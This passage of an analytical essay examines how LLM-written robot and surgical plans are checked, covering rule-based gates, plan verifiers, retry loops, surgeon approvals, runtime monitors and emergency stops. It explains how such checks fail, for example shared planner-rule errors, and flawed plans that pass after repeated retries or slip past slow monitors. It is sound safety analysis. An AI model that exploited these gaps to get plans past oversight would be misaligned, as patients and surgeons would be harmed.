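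Other researchers have tested planning on recordings of real operations, without a robot. *Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented LLM-SAP, which predicts the surgeon's next action from video of gallbladder removal. The best model's first choice was right for 47 percent of 57 test samples. Each clip ends when the action changes, which leaves four possible labels, so a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time. Training one model on examples generated by GPT-4o increased how often its top two choices included the right answer, from 60 to 79 percent.

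The five labels are aspiration, coagulation, dissection, tissue retraction and vessel clipping. There is no label for cutting the duct, so the test can't show whether a model would clip before it cuts. The paper also gives a "relaxed" score that counts a prediction as correct if the surgeon performed the action one step later. This makes sense for forecasting, but it would count some actions predicted in the wrong order as correct.

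Matching what a surgeon did is a doubtful standard anyway, because the surgeon may have broken protocol and other orders may be equally safe. Li and colleagues therefore had two experienced surgeons turn an existing protocol for gastric bypass into explicit rules. The rules specify which steps each phase of the operation requires or allows, and which must come before others. They then asked ten open models to plan from video of 140 operations. The best scores at each stage were:

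| What the model received | Plans for the current phase that obeyed every rule | Plans for the next phase that obeyed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Video, the current phase and the completed steps | 31% | 47% |
| The same, plus the current step | 51% | 41% |
| The same, plus a list of the steps in each phase | 73% | 71% |
| The same, plus descriptions of the steps | 70% | 89% |

The list of steps helped most, but it also supplied part of the answer, since the rules forbid steps that don't belong in a phase. Even so, the results support the point about unstated knowledge. The models were fairly small, and larger ones might need less help. In *LADDER*, an October 2026 benchmark of non-surgical robot tasks, the best models scored 93.1 percent at breaking a task into steps. For robots with learned controllers, handling the objects was the main bottleneck.

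### Plans that work and cause harm

A model can be good at planning and still write dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 non-surgical tasks. The tasks come from household robot benchmarks, a database of social norms, and injury records from US emergency departments.

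For each task, the model receives the starting facts, the goal and the action library. The facts include clues to any danger, such as "a child is near the table," but the model doesn't see the rule that putting a knife on that table is dangerous. A separate program has the rule and keeps a danger count *d*, which starts at zero. If action *i* is dangerous in the current state, then

*d*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ₋₁ + δ,

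where δ is the danger the action adds. Otherwise *d* stays the same. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with *d* still at zero. Putting the knife on the table fails this test, while shutting it in a drawer passes.

The main experiment gave 23 models a set of 1,044 hard tasks. Five models completed more than 90 percent of them, but the share of their completed plans that were also safe ranged from only 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81 percent for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of tasks, yet more than 28 percent of its plans were dangerous. Zhang, Qu and colleagues picked the hard tasks because seven models did badly on them, so these rates probably overstate the danger across the full benchmark. They ran the models in November 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

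A consistency check like the one from Xu and colleagues would pass every dangerous plan that reached the goal, unless someone had added the danger rules as safety constraints.

The benchmark also separates planning ability from awareness of danger. For each model, the safety rate was close to

*S* ≈ *F* × *SI*,

where *F* is the share of plans that reach the goal and *SI*, or "safety intention," is the share that avoid danger, whether or not they could run. If a model has 50 percent on both, about 25 percent of its plans are workable and safe, and another 25 percent are workable and dangerous. If its planning then becomes perfect and its awareness of danger doesn't improve, both shares rise to 50 percent. The model completes twice as many tasks safely, but it also writes twice as many plans that a robot could carry out and hurt someone.

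Open models showed a similar pattern as they grew. From the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, *F* rose from 0.5 to 52.5 percent, but *SI* rose only from 41 to 52 percent. Three proprietary reasoning models had a higher *SI*, between 71 and 81 percent, but their developers haven't published enough about the training to explain why.

These rates don't transfer to surgery, but some of the errors could. In one example, a kitchen robot adds salt without first checking how salty the dish is. A typical safe plan in DESPITE is only one action longer than the dangerous one, and in surgery that action might be confirming which duct the clips are on. Models also did worse when the danger was to something other than a person or the robot, usually a nearby object unrelated to the goal. The common bile duct is similarly at risk when the goal is to divide the cystic duct.

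When the researchers added as many as 64 irrelevant actions to the library, GPT-5-mini still completed nearly every task, but its safety rate fell by 23 percentage points. A surgical robot with a large action library could have the same problem, and testing only whether its plans reach their goals would not reveal it.

### Screening the request and attaching a contract

One response is to look for hazards before any plan exists. SafeGate, the system from Obi and colleagues that authorized none of 100 unsafe commands, does this in its first stage. A language model examines the command three times: alone, with a description of the surroundings, and with whatever is known about the person the robot is serving. Each time, the model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that would remain after the task. It must also list missing information instead of assuming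 the command is safe.

The next stage matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote. A fixed program then applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. If a severe hazard can't be prevented, reject the command.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask a person.
3. If the library has no template for a hazard, stop until someone adds one.
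4. If critical information is missing, ask a person.
5. If the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists, ask a person.
6. Otherwise, authorize the command.

If SafeGate authorizes the command, it combines the matching templates into a safety contract made of invariants, guards and abort conditions. For "divide the cystic duct," a surgical version might have a guard requiring the surgeon to confirm the duct before any cut, and an abort condition for heavy bleeding. The planner receives the contract in ordinary words, and a program then steps through the plan to test every condition. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.

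SafeGate authorized 77 of 83 safe commands and no unsafe ones. GPT-4o alone, with a suitable prompt, also authorized no unsafe commands, but it authorized only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. It did so for 28 percent of them, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o alone. A surgical team could reasonably want more questions, though a household might prefer fewer.

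SafeGate also blocked all 30 scenes in a household simulator, but every scene was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts and the plan check on a real robot but reported only qualitative results, so it is unclear how many bad plans the contracts would stop.

The templates would need rewriting for surgery because they draw on a standard for personal care robots. The first rule would need particular care because surgery injures tissue on purpose, and a system that treats every cut as a severe, unpreventable hazard would reject the operation.

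### Looking for misplaced, missing and redundant steps

*VerifyLLM* checks the plan itself. A language model first translates the task description into temporal logic. A program checks the formula's syntax, and if the formula is malformed, the model generates a new version, up to three times. A language model then reviews the plan one action at a time, using the neighboring actions and the terms from the formula. It can keep the action, move it, remove it, or insert a missing step before it.

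The paper's example is a plan for making tea that pours the tea twice and never puts any tea in the cup. The corrected plan adds a tea bag before the water and drops the second pour. For a shorter version of the task ("Heat water, add tea, serve"), the formula is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve).

This formula requires each action to happen at some point, but in any order, so serving the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. Similarly, F(clip) ∧ F(cut) would allow a robot to cut a duct before clipping it. Both formulas would pass the syntax check.

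The main test used 71 household instructions and plans from a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. With Claude as the checker, the average errors per plan, measured against a reference plan, were:

| Version | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| After checking | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| After checking, without temporal logic | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

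Order errors fell by more than 40 percent, but the number of missing steps barely changed. That is a serious weakness for surgery, where a plan may omit the step that confirms the anatomy. Leaving out the temporal logic made little difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the language model's judgment.

Even the improvement in order is hard to interpret. The score compares the generated plan with the reference plan position by position. If the reference plan is A, B, C, D, E and the generated plan is B, C, D, E, the score counts four order errors, although the remaining steps are in the right order. The score can also fall just because the checker has deleted steps, and an empty plan would have no order errors.

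Li and colleagues ran a clearer test of whether models notice steps in the wrong order. They gave six models 191 gastric bypass sequences that obeyed the surgeons' rules and 199 that didn't. The percentages imply that 71 of the faulty sequences contained only order errors. Results for four of the models were:

| Model | Correct sequences accepted | Order errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% | 11.3% |
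| GPT 5.2 | 97.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 80.3% |

To test for leaks, the surgeon clamps the bowel, injects dye and checks whether any leaks out. One faulty sequence put the injection before the clamping, so the dye could have run downstream. ChatGPT approved it because all the required steps were there. Claude caught most ordering errors but also rejected more than a third of the correct sequences.

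The models received descriptions of the steps and phases but not the surgeons' rules, because the rules defined the right answers. This makes the test hard, but it is realistic for a hospital that hopes a model can supply rules nobody has written. If the rules already exist, a short program can use them to catch every violation they cover.

### When the plan and the rule share an error

A hospital might also use a language model to write the rules for checking the plan. In the farm robot system from Zuzuárregui and Carpin, the model that writes the rules doesn't receive the plan, so it can't copy the plan's mistakes. But it starts from the same request as the planning model, and both models may misinterpret that request.

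Suppose a surgeon says "clip and divide the duct," and both models take "the duct" to mean the common bile duct. The plan clips and cuts the wrong duct, and the rule forbids cutting the common bile duct before clipping it. A model checker would correctly prove that the plan obeys the rule.

If each model misreads one request in ten and the errors are independent, both misread one request in 100, and some of those misreadings will conflict and trigger an alarm. If the same ambiguous wording misleads both models in the same way, nearly one request in ten could produce a wrong plan and a matching wrong rule. Using models from different developers may reduce these shared errors, but it can't remove an ambiguity in the request.

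In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in RoboGuard, one of the rule-based systems that Obi and colleagues also tested. RoboGuard uses a language model to write temporal logic rules for each scene, then enforces them. In their experiments, every harmful plan that got through was traced to a wrong rule. In one case, the danger was an oven left on with its door open, and the generated rule was "never switch the oven off." In another, the request was to move a carbon monoxide detector to a closet shelf. The rules forbade switching the detector off but not unplugging it, and they included the dangerous request itself by requiring the detector to end up on the shelf.

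A model can also misread the goal or the starting facts. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) lists "successful plans but wrong goal" among its types of failure. In one example, the request was to move an object to the cutting board, but the robot's plan, though valid, was to move it to a plate. In a robot demonstration by Xu and colleagues, a vision-language model supplies the starting facts for both the planner and the checker, so one misidentified object could cause errors in both.

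Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, uses more stages. It splits a request into parts, discards the harmful ones, and sets a goal based on the rest. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, has a model judge and refine each plan up to seven times, and merges the plans two at a time until one satisfies every rule. The planner also writes an explanation of why its plan is safe, but the judge never sees it, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the judge's assessment.

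On 97 household instructions, most of which mixed acceptable and harmful requests, RuleGraph produced no harmful plans and handled 84 percent of the instructions correctly. The next best system handled 20 percent correctly, mostly because it accepted or refused each instruction as a whole. When a single stage of RuleGraph had to handle all the rules at once, two plans were harmful and only 67 percent of instructions were handled correctly, so splitting up the work seems to help. But GPT-4o filled every role in these tests, and a gap in its medical knowledge could affect the rule, the plan and the judgment.

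Human review can catch some of these errors. A language model also wrote the tasks and danger rules for DESPITE, and separate automatic checks, including one by a language model, rejected 46 percent of the tasks. People then reviewed the 18,219 that passed and rejected 33 percent of those, because the danger rules were incomplete or questionable or the setting made no sense for a robot. The reviewers were deliberately strict, so not every rejected task contained a serious error. Still, it would be unwise to let a surgical robot rely on machine-written rules that no person has read.

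It is probably best for clinicians to write the rules and for the model to write only the plan. "No cutting before the clips are on" applies to every gallbladder removal, so a hospital can spend 20 hours reviewing that rule and then use it for 1,000 patients, even if every plan is new. The gastric bypass rules show that surgeons can do this for a whole operation, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that the work doesn't readily scale to new procedures or hospitals. Some details will always depend on the patient, such as which structure in the image is the cystic duct. The model can propose those, and the surgeon can confirm each one separately.

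### Retrying until the check passes

When a plan is rejected, many systems have the language model write another, which can take only seconds. If the check can miss errors, each new attempt gives a faulty plan another chance to pass.

Suppose half of a planner's plans are sound, and the check passes all the sound plans and a tenth of the flawed ones. After one try, 50 percent of tasks have a sound plan, 5 percent have a flawed plan that passed, and 45 percent have no plan. If the planner keeps trying until a plan passes, every task gets a plan. Sound and flawed plans still pass in a ratio of 50 to 5, so about 91 percent of tasks end with a sound plan and 9 percent with a flawed one.

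In general, if a share *q* of plans are sound and a share *f* of flawed plans pass, the share of tasks that end with a flawed plan after unlimited retries is

(1 − *q*)*f* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

How often the final plan is flawed depends heavily on the planner. With the same checker, a planner ends with a flawed plan on about 1 percent of tasks if 90 percent of its plans are sound, but on 47 percent of tasks if only 10 percent are sound.

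This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If it is, retrying doesn't make a passing plan any less trustworthy, because one passing plan in 11 is flawed however many tries are allowed. But suppose instead that the planner always writes a sound plan for half the tasks and never does for the other half, perhaps because it lacks some piece of anatomical knowledge. The results after one try are the same, but retrying then does much more harm:

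| Tries allowed | Tasks that end with a flawed plan, all equally hard | Tasks that end with a flawed plan, half impossible for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 13.6% |
| 7 | 9.1% | 26.1% |
| No limit | 9.1% | 50.0% |

The right-hand column applies if each new flawed plan has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing. A real planner's results probably fall between the two columns.

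Feedback from the checker can help the planner write a sound plan on the next try. It can also lead the planner to fix only the errors the checker reports and leave the ones it can't detect. A limit on retries, like the one in SafeGate, at least sends the hardest cases back to a person.

The surgeon should also see how many tries a plan took to pass. In the right-hand column, every sound plan passes on the first try, so any plan that passes later is flawed.

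## When the operation departs from the approved plan

Even a sound plan that passes every check on the first try can end in a harmful operation. To get from "this plan passed inspection" to "this operation will be safe," a hospital has to rely on at least five premises:

1. The specification covers the hazards that matter.
2. The symbols in the plan match the patient's anatomy.
3. The robot performs each step as the model describes it.
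4. The patient has not changed since the approval.
5. The plan the robot executes is the plan the surgeon approved.

If each premise fails in 2 percent of operations, at least one fails in 2 to 10 percent, depending on how often the failures coincide. The patient may be unharmed when a premise fails, but the inspection is then no longer a good reason to expect a safe operation.

### How each premise can fail

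Sensible safety rules can still miss a hazard. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that removed the appendix from live rabbits, using electric current to divide the tissue. Current could flow only if the controller's request passed a threshold twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock allowed it. None of the automatic conditions checked which tissue was between the jaws, so if they had closed on healthy bowel, the operator would have had to prevent the burn.

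A grounding error can exist from the start, as when the label "cystic duct" is attached to the common bile duct. A label can also be correct at approval and become wrong a minute later, for instance if an instrument briefly hides two neighboring tubes and the tracking software swaps their labels.

The robot can also be wrong about how far the operation has progressed. Yee and colleagues divided the appendectomy into four phases and trained a program to recognize the current one from video. On the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgment at only 24.6 percent of control steps, so the surgeon set the phase with a key. In simulation, the controller completed its approach to the tissue in 81 percent of runs when it had the correct phase, but only 25 percent when the phase came from a program trained on video of the demonstrations.

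Consistency checks assume that every action works as intended, but robots often fail at simple steps. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), learned controllers picked up a simulated needle in 10 of 20 attempts and inserted a small tube in 14 of 20. If a clip slides off during surgery and the plan goes straight on to cutting, the robot cuts a duct that nothing is holding shut. A test after the clipping step would help, provided it checks the clip itself and not just whether the clipping command finished.

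The patient can change after the plan is approved. Hu's suction tool might clear a circle 3 mm across. If a patch of residue that size moves 3 mm after the scan, a tool following the approved path misses it completely and removes healthy tissue next to it, unless the robot uses the endoscope to correct its aim. Bleeding is worse because it can hide the landmarks and make the approved next step wrong.

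Finally, the robot may execute something the surgeon never approved, because the software has replaced part of the plan.

### When an approval is out of date

An approval is outdated if the plan has changed in a way the surgeon hasn't accepted, or if a fact the surgeon relied on is no longer true. The time since approval is a poor guide to whether either has happened. Approval of a bone cut may still be valid after an hour if the bone is clamped in place, but heavy bleeding can make an approval outdated within ten seconds.

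A practical start would be to store each approval with the facts assumed in the consistency check, and have the software withdraw the approval if a sensor contradicts one of them. This can't cover everything, because a surgeon also relies on facts that nobody wrote down, such as the patient's blood pressure being stable.

As a rough rule, I think the surgeon should decide again if a change affects a structure that wasn't in the approved plan, adds a step the robot can't undo, removes a check, or depends on a new identification. Asking for a new approval after every change would be excessive, since a robot makes small corrections all the time.

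 The same plan can need a new approval too, if the patient has started to bleed.

RoboAssist, the humanoid assistant from Jia and colleagues, can change its plan piece by piece. The software keeps one record of what the surgical team has done and will probably do next, and another of the robot's own tasks. Gates link the two records. For example, the robot may have to wait for disinfection to finish before it delivers instruments or gauze. The robot can fetch the gauze when the software predicts that disinfection is nearly over, but the gate opens only after an observation or a person's confirmation. If later evidence contradicts the confirmation, the software cancels it and the tasks that depend on it.

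When a request or the scene changes, RoboAssist finds the earliest unfinished task that no longer works, keeps the tasks before it, and rewrites the plan from there onward. In the trials with changed delivery orders, RoboAssist succeeded 13 times out of 16, while a version that rewrote every unfinished task succeeded 11 times. That difference could easily be luck. The time saving is clearer, as RoboAssist took an average of 1.20 seconds to revise the plan, compared with 3.62 for the other version.

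The published procedure has no step for a person to approve the new tasks. That seems fine for fetching gauze in a mock operating room. But if the same method planned clips and cuts, then about a second after the change the robot could start a task the surgeon had never seen. If the surgeon had to approve the new tasks first, saving 2.4 seconds of computing would hardly matter next to half a minute of reading. The method would help more by leaving the surgeon fewer new tasks to read.

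Tasks that a revision leaves unchanged may still need review. Suppose a surgeon approved the positions of two clips because the robot was going to cut between them. If the revision moves only the cut, the clips will be in the wrong place. So the screen should show the whole plan with the new tasks marked.

Surgeon approval could also work like one of RoboAssist's gates. "The surgeon has approved this path" would be a condition for cutting, and the software would close the gate whenever the path changed or a fact behind the approval turned out to be false. The authorization rule for the tumor-residue tree covers new paths but not changes in the patient.

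### Approve again, stay within limits, or stop

A hospital has three basic options when a plan changes during an operation:

| Policy | Burden | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon approves every change | The operation waits each time | The surgeon starts accepting changes out of habit |
| The robot may make changes within preset limits | Engineers and surgeons must set and test the limits beforehand | The limits miss a hazard, or small changes add up |
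| The robot stops automatically | Someone must be ready to take over at any moment | Stopping itself harms the patient |

If every change needed approval, twenty changes at 30 seconds each would add ten minutes to an operation, and the results from radiotherapy chart rounds give little reason to expect the twentieth review to be as careful as the first.

Preset limits avoid most of these interruptions, but the software should measure each change from the path the surgeon approved, not from the previous revision. If it measures from the previous revision and allows changes of up to 1 mm, ten revisions can move the path 10 mm without exceeding the limit.

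Staff also have to decide what to do when a measurement is outside the limits. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon compared six measurements with their ranges in the training demonstrations before handing over control. In two of the three operations that the controller completed, only four of the six were within range, and the controller took over anyway. Both operations went well, but the surgeon was free to hand over control despite the out-of-range measurements, so the ranges served as a warning rather than a limit.

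It probably makes sense to combine the policies, choosing one for each action by how easily someone can undo it. The robot could adjust its movements through open space within limits, ask for approval again before it clips, cuts or burns anything, and stop if it can't determine which case applies.

### Operating without a complete plan

Some robots have no complete plan to approve. SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot that operated on gallbladders outside the body, chooses its next step as it works. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes a high-level model that produces two plain-language instructions: the current task and a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. A flag determines which instruction goes to a second model that moves the instruments. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the high-level model makes a new decision every three seconds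 from the five latest camera images, and the second model generates about two seconds of motion at a time.

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot completed the clipping and cutting on all eight test gallbladders without human intervention, though people still loaded clips and changed tools while it paused. It had not encountered any of the eight in training. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the clipping and cutting make up one of about three large portions of the operation. In a separate comparison, using instruments modified so that they didn't clip or cut, the robot was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon.

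The robot made mistakes and corrected them. The project page shows the clip applier overshooting its target, the grasper missing the gallbladder, and the clip applier moving to clip both tubes when it should have clipped only one. The last mistake is the most worrying for plan checking, because the instruction may well have been correct, and a surgeon who had approved all 17 steps beforehand could not have caught it.

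The high-level model chose the right next step 97 percent of the time, was right about whether a correction was needed 95 percent of the time, and chose the right correction, out of 18 possible types, 70 percent of the time. If the model made just one independent choice for each of the 17 steps, it would complete them all without an error only about 60 percent of the time. Since all eight operations succeeded, some wrong instructions were probably harmless or corrected later. But the robot can only correct a mistake that is still reversible. It can move a badly aimed clip applier back, but it can't undo a cut, and scissors can cut through a duct in less than the three seconds between decisions.

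Inspectors can still examine three things before such a robot operates.

Reviewers can examine the actions the robot is permitted to take. The steps and types of correction form a short list, so a separate program could block the instruction to cut until the clipping steps are complete. That program wouldn't control the movements themselves, because the second model determines how far the robot moves when the instruction says "to the right."

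They can also set limits that apply whatever the models produce, such as a maximum force or a protected zone. A condition proved at design time, as in the three-phase proposal from Karlsruhe, would work well as such a limit. In the rabbit experiment, the controller had to abort if an instrument deviated more than 5 mm from its entry point. The largest deviation under the learned controller was 0.84 mm.

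They can also examine the test record, which is thin. SRT-H succeeded in all eight attempts, but the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is still about 31 percent. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports that a single-camera version of SRT-H had almost the same success rate in a learned simulator as on the real robot. Simulation might therefore make larger tests practical, but the comparison had only nine trials. Testing is also limited in the wider field. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants, in which 62 percent of the evaluations used artificial models of the body and the rest used simulation or tissue outside the body.

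The record has to come from a robot that is acting, even if only in simulation. Yee and colleagues found that a controller could get better at predicting a surgeon's recorded movements while becoming more dangerous. As they let training adjust more of the image-processing network, the average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated runs that strained the entry point too far rose from 6 to 69 percent, so an inspector who looked only at prediction error would have picked the version that did this most often.

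The surgeon can also approve the operation in stages. The rabbit appendectomies worked roughly this way. The surgeon decided when each phase began, and the controller finished three of the four operations.

### Checking while the robot works

Runtime monitoring, which checks rules while the robot is working, complements inspection because it can test the premises that inspection has to assume. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each condition, the assumption, the signal that tests it and how often that signal updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the problem. For example, a monitor could use the endoscope image to check five times a second that a patch of tumor hasn't moved. If the patch moved past a 1 mm threshold, the robot would lift the tool within a fifth of a second and ask the surgeon to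 approve a new path.

A monitor must raise its alarm in time to prevent harm, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues built a monitor that learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when the camera image doesn't fit the recent images and the commanded motion. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6 percent of 320 failures, with false alarms in 2.5 percent of 80 successful runs. The average delay was 0.98 seconds. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels almost 10 mm in that time, so the alarm could come soon enough to correct a slipping grasp but too late to protect a vessel 2 mm away.

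These results are probably a best case. The researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately, and the monitor detected 98.7 percent of those, compared with 87.8 percent of the failures that occurred naturally. The tissue was synthetic, and the "blood" was an effect added to the images. With a fixed camera, the monitor detected only 46.2 percent of all failures, and a hospital may not be able to put a camera on the instrument's wrist.

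Simple sensors can react much faster than a model that watches for hazards on camera. In RoboAssist, the force sensors triggered a response in about 20 milliseconds, while the model took 4.8 seconds. But a force limit can't detect a misplaced clip, so a surgical robot would need both kinds of monitor.

Neither kind is a good safeguard against a grounding error. If the robot neatly clips and cuts the common bile duct, the forces are normal and the motion looks successful. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the related point that one sensing failure can undermine both the decision to allow an action and the fallback meant to protect against it. The surgeon must therefore still confirm the duct, even with a good monitor.

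### Why stopping can be dangerous

When a monitor raises an alarm, the obvious response is to stop the robot. This worked well for the fourth rabbit. A joint-limit check halted one arm as the controller was taking over, before the controller had acted on any tissue, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand.

Stopping halfway through a step can be much riskier. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, using the same model of humanoid as RoboAssist on a factory task. A humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power, so an emergency stop has to move it into a stable standing position. The researchers call a state safely stoppable if the robot has at least a chosen probability of reaching that position without a fall or collision. They simulated stops at moments sampled evenly from the task, and between 28 and 35 percent were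 unsafe. Most of the unsafe stops happened while the robot was picking up or putting down an object, when its arms could hit something as they moved back.

A surgical robot can harm the patient by letting go or by freezing in place. If it is pinching a bleeding vessel, letting go restarts the bleeding. If it freezes while holding tissue, the patient's breathing can pull the tissue against the gripper. RoboAssist's emergency stop keeps the robot still until someone releases the stop, which is sensible for a robot carrying gauze but could be harmful for one holding a vessel.

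False alarms make this more serious. If a monitor with a 2.5 percent false-alarm rate checked each of 17 steps separately, about 35 percent of otherwise successful operations would have at least one unnecessary stop.

The plan should therefore specify how the robot stops during each step, and inspectors should check those instructions like any others. The robot can halt if it is in open space. If it is gripping tissue, it might hold on but limit the force until the surgeon takes over. If a clip is half closed, the right response depends on whether the surgeon has confirmed the duct's identity.

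A safe stop also doesn't mean the robot can carry on. If it stopped because of bleeding, the earlier approval is outdated, and someone has to look at the anatomy again before the next step. Designers can make this easier by placing approvals where the robot has to wait anyway. SRT-H, for example, already pauses for a person to replace the clip applier with scissors. The clips are then on and the duct is still uncut, so the surgeon can check both before anyone fits the scissors.
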